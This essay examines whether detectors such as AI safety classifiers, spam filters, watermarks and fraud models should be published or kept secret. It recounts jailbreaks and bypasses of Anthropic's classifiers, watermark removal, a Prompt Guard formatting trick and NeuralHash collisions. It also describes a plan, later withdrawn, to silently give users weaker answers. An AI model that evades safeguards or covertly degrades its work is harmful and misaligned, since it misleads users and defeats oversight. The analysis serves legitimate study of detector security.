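Two government bodies test safeguards for AI companies under voluntary agreements, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company lists what it gave them:

- prototypes of the classifiers before they went into use
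- versions of its models with no protection, partial protection and full protection
- descriptions of the safeguards' architecture, lists of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on forbidden content
- the classifiers' scores while an attack was in progress

Each form of access saves an attacker different work. With an unprotected model, testers can check that a method produces useful answers before they try to get it past the classifiers. With design documents, they don't have to guess at the design. With live scores, they can judge each small change, whereas bounty hunters had to learn mainly from what the system blocked. The attacker in the MELON test did better with the description and code, so government testers plausibly also found weaknesses that a less informed attacker would have missed.

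Anthropic says the testers found universal jailbreaks that disguised harmful content or scattered it through a longer text. The company redesigned the safeguards in response to one of these, because it judged that blocking only that method would leave similar ones open. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally. Anthropic says the deeper access made more sophisticated discoveries possible, and the long collaboration let testers get to know the system. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases.

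The testers confirm part of this. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and that this helped its evaluations. But neither side has published a comparison in which similar teams attacked the same classifiers with and without the extra access. The government teams also had unusual expertise, so nobody can tell how many of their findings came from the documents and scores rather than skill.

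This arrangement weakens a common argument for publishing a detector's design, that outsiders need to see the design to test the detector. The maker can let a few outsiders test it without making the design public. But the public then has to rely on testers the company approved, and mostly learns their results from the company.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most eventful test of such safeguards so far concerns hacking. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, and when they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions, and that it had made the classifiers strict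 on purpose. It thought that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes several groups of attackers. For the tests, Anthropic wrote hacking tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

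| Attacker | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two successes on single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
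| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | One attack on the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of short tasks |

The public bounty found no universal jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours, which is compatible with a rate of one every 330 hours. Its participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They couldn't connect their own programs to the model to automate an attack or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The private bounty tested the real system instead of a similar one, but attracted few attempts because participants had to verify their identity and had little time.

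Expert testers again got further than the crowd. The UK institute developed a method that worked on single questions within hours, and extended it to parts of longer attacks in about two more days. When Fable 5 came out, the institute was still testing and had not reliably completed whole tasks. It cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had been quickly adapting its methods to a new kind of task. Anthropic therefore released the model knowing that skilled testers were making progress, and their work did not determine the release schedule. Anthropic had said that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

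Three days later, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive sensitive technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

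The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and its chief executive also discussed the matter with US officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

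Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, objected that the finding was narrow and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, no leading company could release a new model. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers but gained only abilities they could get elsewhere. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in calling the finding minor.

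The classifier's threshold helps to explain how both sides could be partly right. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. An attacker can therefore bypass these classifiers with a request that a more lenient classifier would have allowed, and the answer may do little damage. A count of bypasses is of little use unless someone also checks what the attacker gained from each one. The tests before release had concentrated on universal jailbreaks and complete hacking tasks, but the model was taken offline because of a narrow finding. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a finding would have to be to justify a recall.

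Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says stops the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known method, so it does not show how long an attacker would need to find a variant that works. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but Anthropic does not say how much more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

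The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic opened a new bounty for hacking-related jailbreaks of the released model, promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began drafting an industry framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

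### Other companies and other detectors

OpenAI's practice overlaps with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to enter voluntary agreements with the two government bodies. OpenAI has also recruited experts in the field to red-team its safeguards against biological weapons. These experts can tell whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory, which Anthropic's automatic grading struggled to do. *Risky Business*, a report by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the detailed system card and extensive outside red-teaming that accompanied OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.

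A maker may misjudge how serious a flaw in its own system is. CyberScoop reports that American government testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, which the company's engineers first thought useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. The testers then combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents. The combination could have let a skilled attacker control the computers that an agent had access to and impersonate its user on other websites. A team that tests each part of a system separately and dismisses whatever looks harmless would have missed this.

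Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, Google's file-type detector, after Google had released it. They could use the detector's exact parameters. Bounty hunters did not have the parameters of Anthropic's classifiers, and neither did government testers, as far as Anthropic's list shows. Nasr and colleagues also measured effort by the number of bytes an attacker had to change, a measure that suits files.

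A success rate like the 20 percent reported for 50 changed bytes is far easier to measure than a handful of finds in half a million queries. If 200 of 1,000 altered files get past a detector, the 95 percent interval runs from about 17.5 to 22.5 percent, and a program can repeat the test overnight after every change to the model. Testers of safety classifiers rarely get such precise numbers, because someone has to invent a universal jailbreak, whereas a program can produce altered files by the thousand. Automated attackers like the one Anthropic used on Fable 5 are starting to narrow this difference, at least for short tasks. That attacker completed 73 percent of those tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5, a gap much too large to attribute to luck.

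## What has happened to detectors whose workings were published?

Some makers have published more about their detectors than Anthropic showed its invited testers. The five cases below are a spam filter, a set of intrusion-detection rules, a text watermark, a group of safety classifiers and an image matcher. Outsiders could read or run a large part of each. These are selected cases and not a controlled comparison, because nobody ran the same detector both openly and in secret.

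### SpamAssassin's rules

SpamAssassin's developers publish every rule and its score. They argue in *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* that publication weakens the filter less than people expect. Many spammers never look at the rules. Others can't respond to them, because some rules match side effects of the software that sends the spam. Most spammers buy or pirate that software, so they have to wait months for a corrected version, and some keep using old versions for years.

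Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, tracked a single rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post on jmason.ie. The rule looked for an oddity in message structure and matched 17.5 percent of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail. It entered the public code in May 2004 and the released product in September. It worked about as well as before between those dates, declined slowly after the release, and still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. Mason picked this rule to show that very successful ones can last, so its record is weak evidence about the average rule.

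SpamAssassin contributor Loren Wilton reports in the project's *Rules Project* that a rule posted to the users' mailing list usually lost about 80 percent of its effectiveness within 16 hours and was nearly useless within a week. Wilton gives no data for the 80 percent figure. Releasing the same kind of rule with the product, which anyone could download, had no visible effect on its effectiveness, and Wilton found this strange. One possible explanation is that spammers see new rules one at a time on a mailing list but among hundreds of others in a download.

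Some spammers tested their messages against the whole SpamAssassin filter. In August 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues got access to 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented to send spam. They report in *The Underground Economy of Spam* that each command server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin. The server automatically checked each customer's message with the filter, and the customer could adjust the message until it passed. In the language of attack research, SpamAssassin was a free surrogate model that needed no queries to any email provider.

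The servers had recorded 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message, of which mail servers accepted 517 billion. Many of the campaigns spread malware or tried to steal passwords. The harm is well documented, but it is unclear how much SpamAssassin, the open filter, contributed to it. Other filters may have put accepted messages in junk folders, and without SpamAssassin the spammers could have tested their messages against something else.

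Blacklists of sending computers hampered the Cutwail spam botnet. About 75 percent of its machines were on at least one blacklist within six hours of coming online, and 90 percent within about 18 hours. Studying the filtering rules could not solve this problem, because blacklists rely on fresh data about senders and remain effective even when their method is public.

The developers chose a similar remedy for their rules. Mason agreed that publication was a problem but thought an open project could do nothing about it except send out new rules faster. Some details stayed private, because each site can set its own scores and threshold and train the learned component on its own mail. Mason also closed a discussion of countermeasures with "let's not talk about them here" and wanted to hold back information that might help convict a spammer.

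### Elastic pays for bypasses

Elastic sells software that watches a company's computers for signs of an intruder, and it publishes the software's rules, which describe suspicious behaviour. A researcher decoded files that the product installs on each computer and posted about their contents. Elastic replied that it had never meant the files to be secret and that nobody could stop a determined person from reading them.

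The files included exceptions, which make the product ignore certain behaviour to avoid disrupting legitimate work. Exceptions are especially useful to an attacker because they show directly what one part of the detector will let through. Elastic answered that it has several layers of defence. For example, a malicious program that borrows a trusted name may avoid one rule, but the malware model and other rules for detecting impostors still check it.

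Elastic began paying for ways around its detection rules in December 2024. In the scenario for the round that ran from January to September 2025, a victim opens a single file downloaded from the web, and the attacker has five minutes to run their own program without triggering an alert. Entrants could read the rules before they started, and an attack that avoided one rule but set off another did not count as a full bypass, so the round was an adaptive test of the whole set.

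However, Elastic's bounty excluded techniques that rely on the rules' exceptions, which are the weakness that publication exposes most directly and which real intruders can still use. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to find unknown weaknesses, since Elastic already knows its exceptions. The company has paid more than $600,000 in bounties since 2017, but that total covers all its products and doesn't show how often anyone got past the rules.

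Reports of bypasses can also be wrong. When one researcher claimed to have bypassed the behaviour rules and run code remotely, Elastic said the reports contained no exploit it could reproduce. No known break-in has been traced to the public rules, but an intruder who avoided them all would leave no alert, so investigators would struggle to establish that the rules had helped the intruder.

### A public watermark with a private key

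Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has the clearest division between a public design and a secret key. As a language model chooses each word, SynthID-Text draws several candidates, scores them with a function that depends on the key and the preceding words, and picks the one with the highest score. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and averages them, and the average is higher for watermarked text than for unwatermarked text.

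Google released the code for its SynthID text watermark in October 2024 so that developers could "introduce their own private key", according to DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). On its *SynthID* page, Google tells developers to keep the whole configuration private, because others could otherwise copy the watermark.

Most attacks published since then do not use the key. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, watermarked answers to 100 prompts and had programs reword them. The watermarked texts scored 0.563 on average and unmarked ones 0.501. The researchers counted a watermark as removed if the score fell below 0.5. The most successful program, a paraphraser, removed 14 percent of the watermarks, and replacing words with synonyms removed 11 percent.

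Those figures make the watermark look too strong, because about half of ordinary text scores above 0.5. The standard deviation of the unmarked scores was 0.009. If they follow a bell curve, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would have a threshold of about

0.501 + 2.33 × 0.009 = 0.522.

The texts with synonyms averaged 0.510 with the same spread, so about 91 percent of them would pass, but they contained nearly 11 times as many grammatical errors as before. The paraphraser left almost no errors, but by the same calculation only about a third of its texts would pass. An attacker who wants fluent text therefore has a harder job.

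In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated attacker 10,000 watermarked responses but neither the key nor access to the detector. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector caught every unaltered watermarked text. After a different paraphraser reworded the texts, it caught between 7 and 19 percent. When the attacker also used patterns learned from the 10,000 responses, it caught between 1 and 4 percent, little more than its false positive rate. Most of the drop in detection came from ordinary paraphrasing, which requires no knowledge of the watermark.

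Forgery tests the key more directly. A forger wants harmful text to look as if somebody else's model wrote it. The detector accepted only 4 to 13 percent of Zhang and colleagues' forgeries. But *DITTO* (2025) reports highly effective forgery using a second model trained on watermarked text to pick up the pattern. If that holds for Google's own deployment, an attacker can get much of the benefit of the key without learning it.

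Google had already published most of the limits these studies found. It warns on its developer page that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and that the watermark is not designed to stop motivated adversaries directly.

The open code made this research easier. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) measured how scores changed as the text changed, but could not measure score changes in Google's image and audio detectors, which return only a verdict. Yet keeping SynthID-Image closed did not prevent attacks on it. *MarkNull* (2026) tested 20 images, using Google's Gemini assistant to check for the watermark, and reports that SynthID-Image failed badly against the more advanced attacks.

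Keeping the key secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check text from Google's models for the watermark. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, one respondent wrote that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, then corrected this to say that it did. A later reply confirmed that no public tool could check such text.

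*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone without the key can use exact feedback from a detection service to assemble text that the detector accepts as watermarked. This gives Google a security reason not to offer such a service, although the paper demonstrated the attack on three detectors that count favoured words, a design related to Google's.

### Public models, private policies

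Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight safety classifier, but the operator can keep the rules private. Llama Guard, which Meta first released in December 2023, is a language model that takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories as input and classifies the conversation as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that apply a written policy, which the operator supplies each time the model runs.

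A private policy passes one of Carlini and colleagues' two tests for a legitimate secret, because an operator can replace it by editing a document, without retraining. It does less well on the other test, because users learn part of the policy from what the classifier blocks. An attacker who has the model can also write several plausible policies and look for a request that passes under all of them. OpenAI published ready-made policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), so an operator who uses them unchanged does not have a private policy.

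Meta published the parameters of Prompt Guard, a smaller classifier that looks for attempts to hijack a language model. About a week later, in July 2024, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence compared these parameters with those of the model Meta had started from and found that training had barely changed some of them. This led the researcher to a trivial change in formatting that got nearly every attack past the classifier. Meta altered how the next version splits up text so that it would resist such changes. Publication thus led to both the bypass and the fix, although someone without the parameters could have guessed the same trick.

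Google's closed Model Armor did not clearly outperform PromptGuard against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, although their attacker could see scores that an operator would normally hide.

### NeuralHash and its secret second check

Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud. A neural network on the phone would turn each photo into a short code, designed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the photo. Apple would then compare the code with a list of codes for known abuse images, using cryptography that hid the list from the phone and photos that didn't match from Apple.

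Such a system must withstand both attackers who alter an abuse image so that it no longer matches and attackers who alter a harmless image so that it does, perhaps to get the image's owner investigated.

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) said that the company would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches. Apple had found three false matches in 100 million images but assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be below one in 10³². But that calculation covers only accidental matches, and an attacker who can produce one false match on purpose can produce 30.

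Apple therefore planned a second check on its own servers, which would apply a different, undisclosed method to any account that reached the limit. This method was well suited to secrecy because Apple could replace it without changing anything on users' phones, and an attacker could query it only after getting 30 matches and would still not see a score.

The first network was much easier to study because it was already in the phone's operating system. On 18 August 2021, a developer published a way to extract it, and within a day others had made pairs of different images with the same code. Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted version was not final and that the second check would guard against false matches. Later that year, Struppek and colleagues showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* that slight changes to an image, sometimes made with ordinary editing,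 could create or prevent a match.

The second check could not have helped against people who prevent their photos from matching, because it would have examined only photos that had already matched. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, after objections mainly about privacy and governments adding other images to the list. The system never ran, so nobody learned whether the secret check would have worked.

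### One tool for everyone, one target for attackers

A non-profit called ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, wants platforms to share detectors and other safety software. It began in early 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. Its supporters compare it to the open-source tools that transformed computer security. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, points out that without shared tools, safety teams have to keep rebuilding the same ones, and that each platform still makes its own policy decisions when tools are shared.

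ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, written for the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, argues that closed systems concentrate risk. ROOST's *Open by Design* responds to the worry that open code helps attackers by saying that ROOST's tools are for detecting, labelling and routing content. The code doesn't reveal the signals that a particular platform relies on, so reading it is not enough to evade that platform's detection.

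Critics reply that openness lets attackers look for weak spots at leisure. Some safety experts told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's open classifiers might give companies a false sense of security. The problem grows with the number of users, because a bypass that works on one copy may work on every copy.

Suppose that a bypass costs $50,000 to develop and earns an attacker $2,000 a year from each platform it works on. If 100 platforms have different detectors, no bypass is worth developing. If they all use the same one, a bypass earns $200,000 a year and pays for itself in three months. But sharing also makes repairs cheaper. If each repair costs $10,000, repairing 100 separate detectors costs $1 million, while repairing a shared one costs $10,000. If the repair reaches every platform within three months, the attacker loses money. The speed of updates therefore matters as much as the openness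 of the code, as SpamAssassin's developers had concluded.

Cutwail is a documented case of criminals practising on a shared detector. Such practice helps most against operators who run the shared version unchanged. In the malware contests, most files that had evaded the open detectors of 2019 failed against a new one. Large platforms can add their own signals and data to a shared tool, but the small platforms that have the most to gain from ROOST's free software are the least likely to have much to add.

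Keeping a detector's code secret avoids only part of the problem if its maker sells the same detector to thousands of customers, because the product is still a shared target. Scan4you's customers tested malware against commercial scanners that anyone could buy, and the weakness in Cylance affected every company that used it.

### What the choice of cases could hide

| Case | What outsiders could study | What stayed secret | What outsiders did | Maker's answer | Recorded harm |
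|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Rules and scores | Each site's settings and training mail | Tuned spam on a local copy | Faster updates | Huge spam campaigns, but the effect of openness is unknown |
| Elastic | Rules and exceptions | Little in the rules themselves | Decoded product files, looked for bypasses | Several layers, a bounty | None known |
| SynthID-Text | Method and code | Keys, Google's detector for its own text | Removed watermarks, forged some | Published the limits | None known |
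| Open safety classifiers | Parameters | Operators' policies, if they wish | Found bypasses | New versions | None known |
| NeuralHash | Design, then the extracted model | List of images, second check | Created and prevented matches | Pointed to the second check, later cancelled the plan | None, never launched |

Entries of "none known" are weak evidence that publication is safe. Successful evasions often leave no trace, and when investigators do find an evasion, they can rarely tell whether the attacker had read the published material or guessed. Much of the record also comes from the detectors' makers, who have reasons to defend their choice to publish.

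Makers decide whether to publish how their detectors work, and those who expect publication to hurt them most usually won't. The open detectors may therefore be the ones that openness would harm least. Elastic, for example, has several layers of defence behind its rules, and Google never promised that its watermark would stop a determined attacker. A company whose only defence was a fragile list of features would probably not appear in the table.

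Selection bias can also make open detectors look weaker than closed ones. Researchers study the detectors they can access, so they publish more bypasses for open detectors even if closed ones are just as weak.

An episode from the early 2000s comes closer to a direct comparison of open and secret filters. SpamAssassin's developers noticed that spammers were adding random text to their messages, which defeats filters that recognise copies of known spam. They assumed that the spammers were reacting to open filters of this type, such as Razor and Pyzor. But by SpamAssassin's account, documentation for a spamming program later showed that its makers had added the feature to get past a secret filter at AOL, then a major email provider. The spammers had apparently learned how that filter worked by trial and error, possibly with test accounts.

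AOL's secrecy did not protect its filter, but AOL was also a much more attractive target than SpamAssassin. In 2005 Mason suggested that spammers might not bother to evade SpamAssassin when they could reach the many people behind AOL's filters instead. If so, the published rule may have lasted so long because spammers had little interest in evading it, and it might have failed much sooner if AOL had used it.

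## Who bears the cost of a secret detector, and what does the law say?

Secrecy can also harm people who never try to evade a detector, because it makes a wrong verdict hard to dispute. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 5 percent of which are machine-written. Its detector catches 90 percent of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 450 of the 500 machine-written essays and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones. Of the 545 writers the university accuses, 95, or about 17 percent, did nothing wrong.

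If b is the share of machine-written essays, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged writers who are innocent is

(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bd].

The answer changes a great deal with b and f, which a student rarely knows. The table keeps the detection rate at 90 percent.

| Machine-written essays | False positive rate | Writers flagged out of 10,000 | Innocent share of those flagged |
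|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | about 460 | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 545 | 17% |
| 5% | 4% | 830 | 46% |
| 1% | 1% | 189 | 52% |

In the last row, most of the students the detector flags are innocent, even though it flags only 1 percent of honest essays. A student can't make this argument to a disciplinary panel without knowing the error rates.

An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups of students. Suppose 1,000 of the essays come from students who learned English later, and that these students use language models as often as everyone else. The detector wrongly flags 5.5 percent of their honest essays and 0.5 percent of other students'. The overall false positive rate is still 1 percent, but 54 percent of the flagged students who learned English later are innocent, compared with 10 percent of the other flagged students.

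### AI-text detectors in education

Real detectors seem to have this problem to varying degrees. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that false positive rates vary widely with the tool, the writing sample and the settings, and are highest for students who learned English later. It also mentions a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments. This is a good result, but the sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 1.9 percent. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest essays would still have a 20 percent chance of flagging none of 160.

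Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, has published some figures of its own. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, one of its vice-presidents says that the company tests its detector to keep false positives under 1 percent, doesn't report scores below 20 percent, and accepts that it will miss some machine-written text. Bloomberg's older article, *Do AI Detectors Work?*, gives Turnitin's false positive rate for sentences as 4 percent. Both figures can be right, because a detector may misjudge a sentence without flagging the whole paper. But Turnitin declined to make the detector available to Bloomberg for testing, so readers had to rely on the company's own figures.

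Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026) reports that the university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. The memo estimates that a false positive rate of 1 percent would have produced about 1,485 wrong accusations. This estimate is slightly too high because it applies the rate to every assessment, including any that a machine wrote. The memo also lists six other research universities that had already banned the detector's use in misconduct cases.

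Dropping a detector also causes problems. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records complaints that the university cancelled it mid-semester and that some courses can't easily replace written assignments with in-class work. If cheating goes unnoticed in those courses, honest students are harmed in another way.

A student can sometimes win without learning how the detector works. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, reportedly got a 100 percent score from Turnitin's detector for a history essay. The university's violation report gave no details of how the detector reached that score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby said his only help came from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students.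 He lost an internal appeal and sued.

In January 2026 a state judge called Adelphi University's finding against Newby "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, Newsday reports. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the court objected because Adelphi had failed to consider Newby's evidence. The ruling therefore concerned the university's procedure and gave accused students no right to examine the detector. Correcting a false positive through a lawsuit is also expensive.

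Publishing error rates would not show a cheat how to change an essay, although Turnitin could fairly object that a full explanation of each flag would help cheats.

### A fraud detector that the court could not check

The Dutch government's SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) could link personal records from 17 categories of data to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Like SpamAssassin, it added up points for each indicator and disregarded cases whose total stayed below a threshold. The government kept the indicators, the model and the data used in each project secret, arguing that disclosure would help cheats avoid detection. Officials could store a report on someone for two years, and the law didn't require them to tell that person.

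Civil-rights groups and others sued. The state told The Hague District Court (2020) that it could not disclose the indicators because people would then adjust their conduct. This argument was plausible for some indicators. One of the government's few public examples was a person who rents several garages in one neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who knew this could register the next vehicle in someone else's name.

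The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that governments may use risk profiles against it. But secrecy had left the state unable to prove its claims about SyRI. The state described the system as a simple decision tree that did not learn from data, but the court said it had no verifiable information with which to assess this. The court also could not check the state's claim that inspectors had validated the model.

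The government had also used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it labelled as problem areas. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background, and couldn't tell whether the safeguards addressed that risk. Officials checked the results for errors, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation on SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

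The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate", but it did not rule that every fraud model must be public. An independent body that examined the indicators in private might have met part of the objection. The court also objected to, among other things, the large amount of data and the lack of an independent review before each project.

### Secrecy by statute

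American tax law gives much more weight to the risk that people will adapt. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns with a secret formula to help choose which to audit. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code exempts the agency from any legal duty to disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this rule in 1981, after Philip and Susan Long had sued for such data under the Freedom of Information Act.

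Secrecy probably works better for selecting tax audits than for filtering spam. Most people file one return a year, and those who aren't audited don't learn whether their return scored low or the IRS had too few auditors. People who are audited know it, and they can produce their records and challenge the result in court. The rule's weakness is that the government decides whether secrecy is necessary, even though it benefits from that secrecy.

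Outsiders may also miss serious errors. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Tax returns don't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Their access to individual tax records made this possible, which suggests that a government can keep its selection formula secret from taxpayers and still let researchers look for bias.

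American courts have tolerated secrecy even in criminal sentencing. NYU Law recounts the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison based partly on a risk score from software whose maker kept its workings secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Wisconsin's highest court upheld the sentence but required warnings about the limits of such scores, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

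### Answers that silently got worse

A company can hide a detector's decisions as well as how it works. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in the system card that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the original wording quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If someone asked about hacking or biology and set off a classifier, they would see that a weaker model had taken over. If they asked about training a large model, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answer by, for example, changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

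*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for making the safeguard invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one could target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

This is a coherent argument, because an attacker who can't see verdicts learns little from each attempt. But honest users can't see them either. A researcher who gets a weakened answer may build on it or publish a benchmark score that understates what the model can do. Anthropic would also have lost a way of finding its mistakes, since users can't report false positives they haven't noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable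 5 "What is protein?" and seeing the system switch to a weaker model, which an invisible safeguard would have hidden. The same question later got a normal answer.

The protest was immediate. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and users couldn't have told when it affected them. On June 10 the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now send flagged requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 and give programmers a reason for each refusal.

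It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change may therefore inconvenience more people, but they can rephrase the request, complain or use another model.

### When secrecy suits the maker

Anthropic writes in the revised system card that it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. It also notes in the same passage that its terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. Restricting rivals can serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

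In 2026 Cofone and Strandburg, law professors who had earlier set out when disclosure leads to harmful gaming, argued that such conflicts of interest are normal. They treat those who make important decisions about people as agents of the public, even those at private companies. These decision-makers know far more than the public about how well their systems work, and other people suffer much of the harm from their errors. The decision-makers can save money by using a poor measure and then cite gaming or trade secrets as a reason to hide it.

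Cofone and Strandburg therefore want makers of important systems to disclose how the systems' decisions are distributed across social groups, along with an "error profile", which gives the rate of each kind of error overall and for each group. Strong differences between groups, or a marked imbalance between the two kinds of error, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the maker could rebut by justifying the pattern. A maker with no error profile would fail the minimum standard, and regulators might ban the system. If there is a real risk of gaming, further details could go to an oversight body instead of the public.

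The detector in the essay example would meet the first condition. Its overall false positive rate of 1 percent looks acceptable, but the rate for students who learned English later is 11 times as high as for other students. The university would then have to explain the difference or reveal more, and could do either without publishing the detector's features.

Cofone and Strandburg's proposal is less convincing for malware scanners. They reason that an accurate measure is usually hard to game. For example, few people would do five years of charity work just to look committed to it. They make an exception for accurate measures that are only incidentally linked to what they measure, such as a gang's meeting place, which the gang can move. Many features of malware are also incidental and can be changed, as the two-feature attack on Drebin showed. Low error rates on ordinary inputs therefore don't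 show that a maker can safely publish everything else.

Strandburg has also suggested building an algorithm that is harder to game and then disclosing it, according to NYU Law. The version of Drebin with capped weights is a step in this direction.

### What the law lets makers withhold

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services above a certain size to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools they use to moderate content. Hosting services must also tell users why they removed a post and whether software was involved. They don't have to explain the removal of deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so spammers don't get an explanation to learn from.

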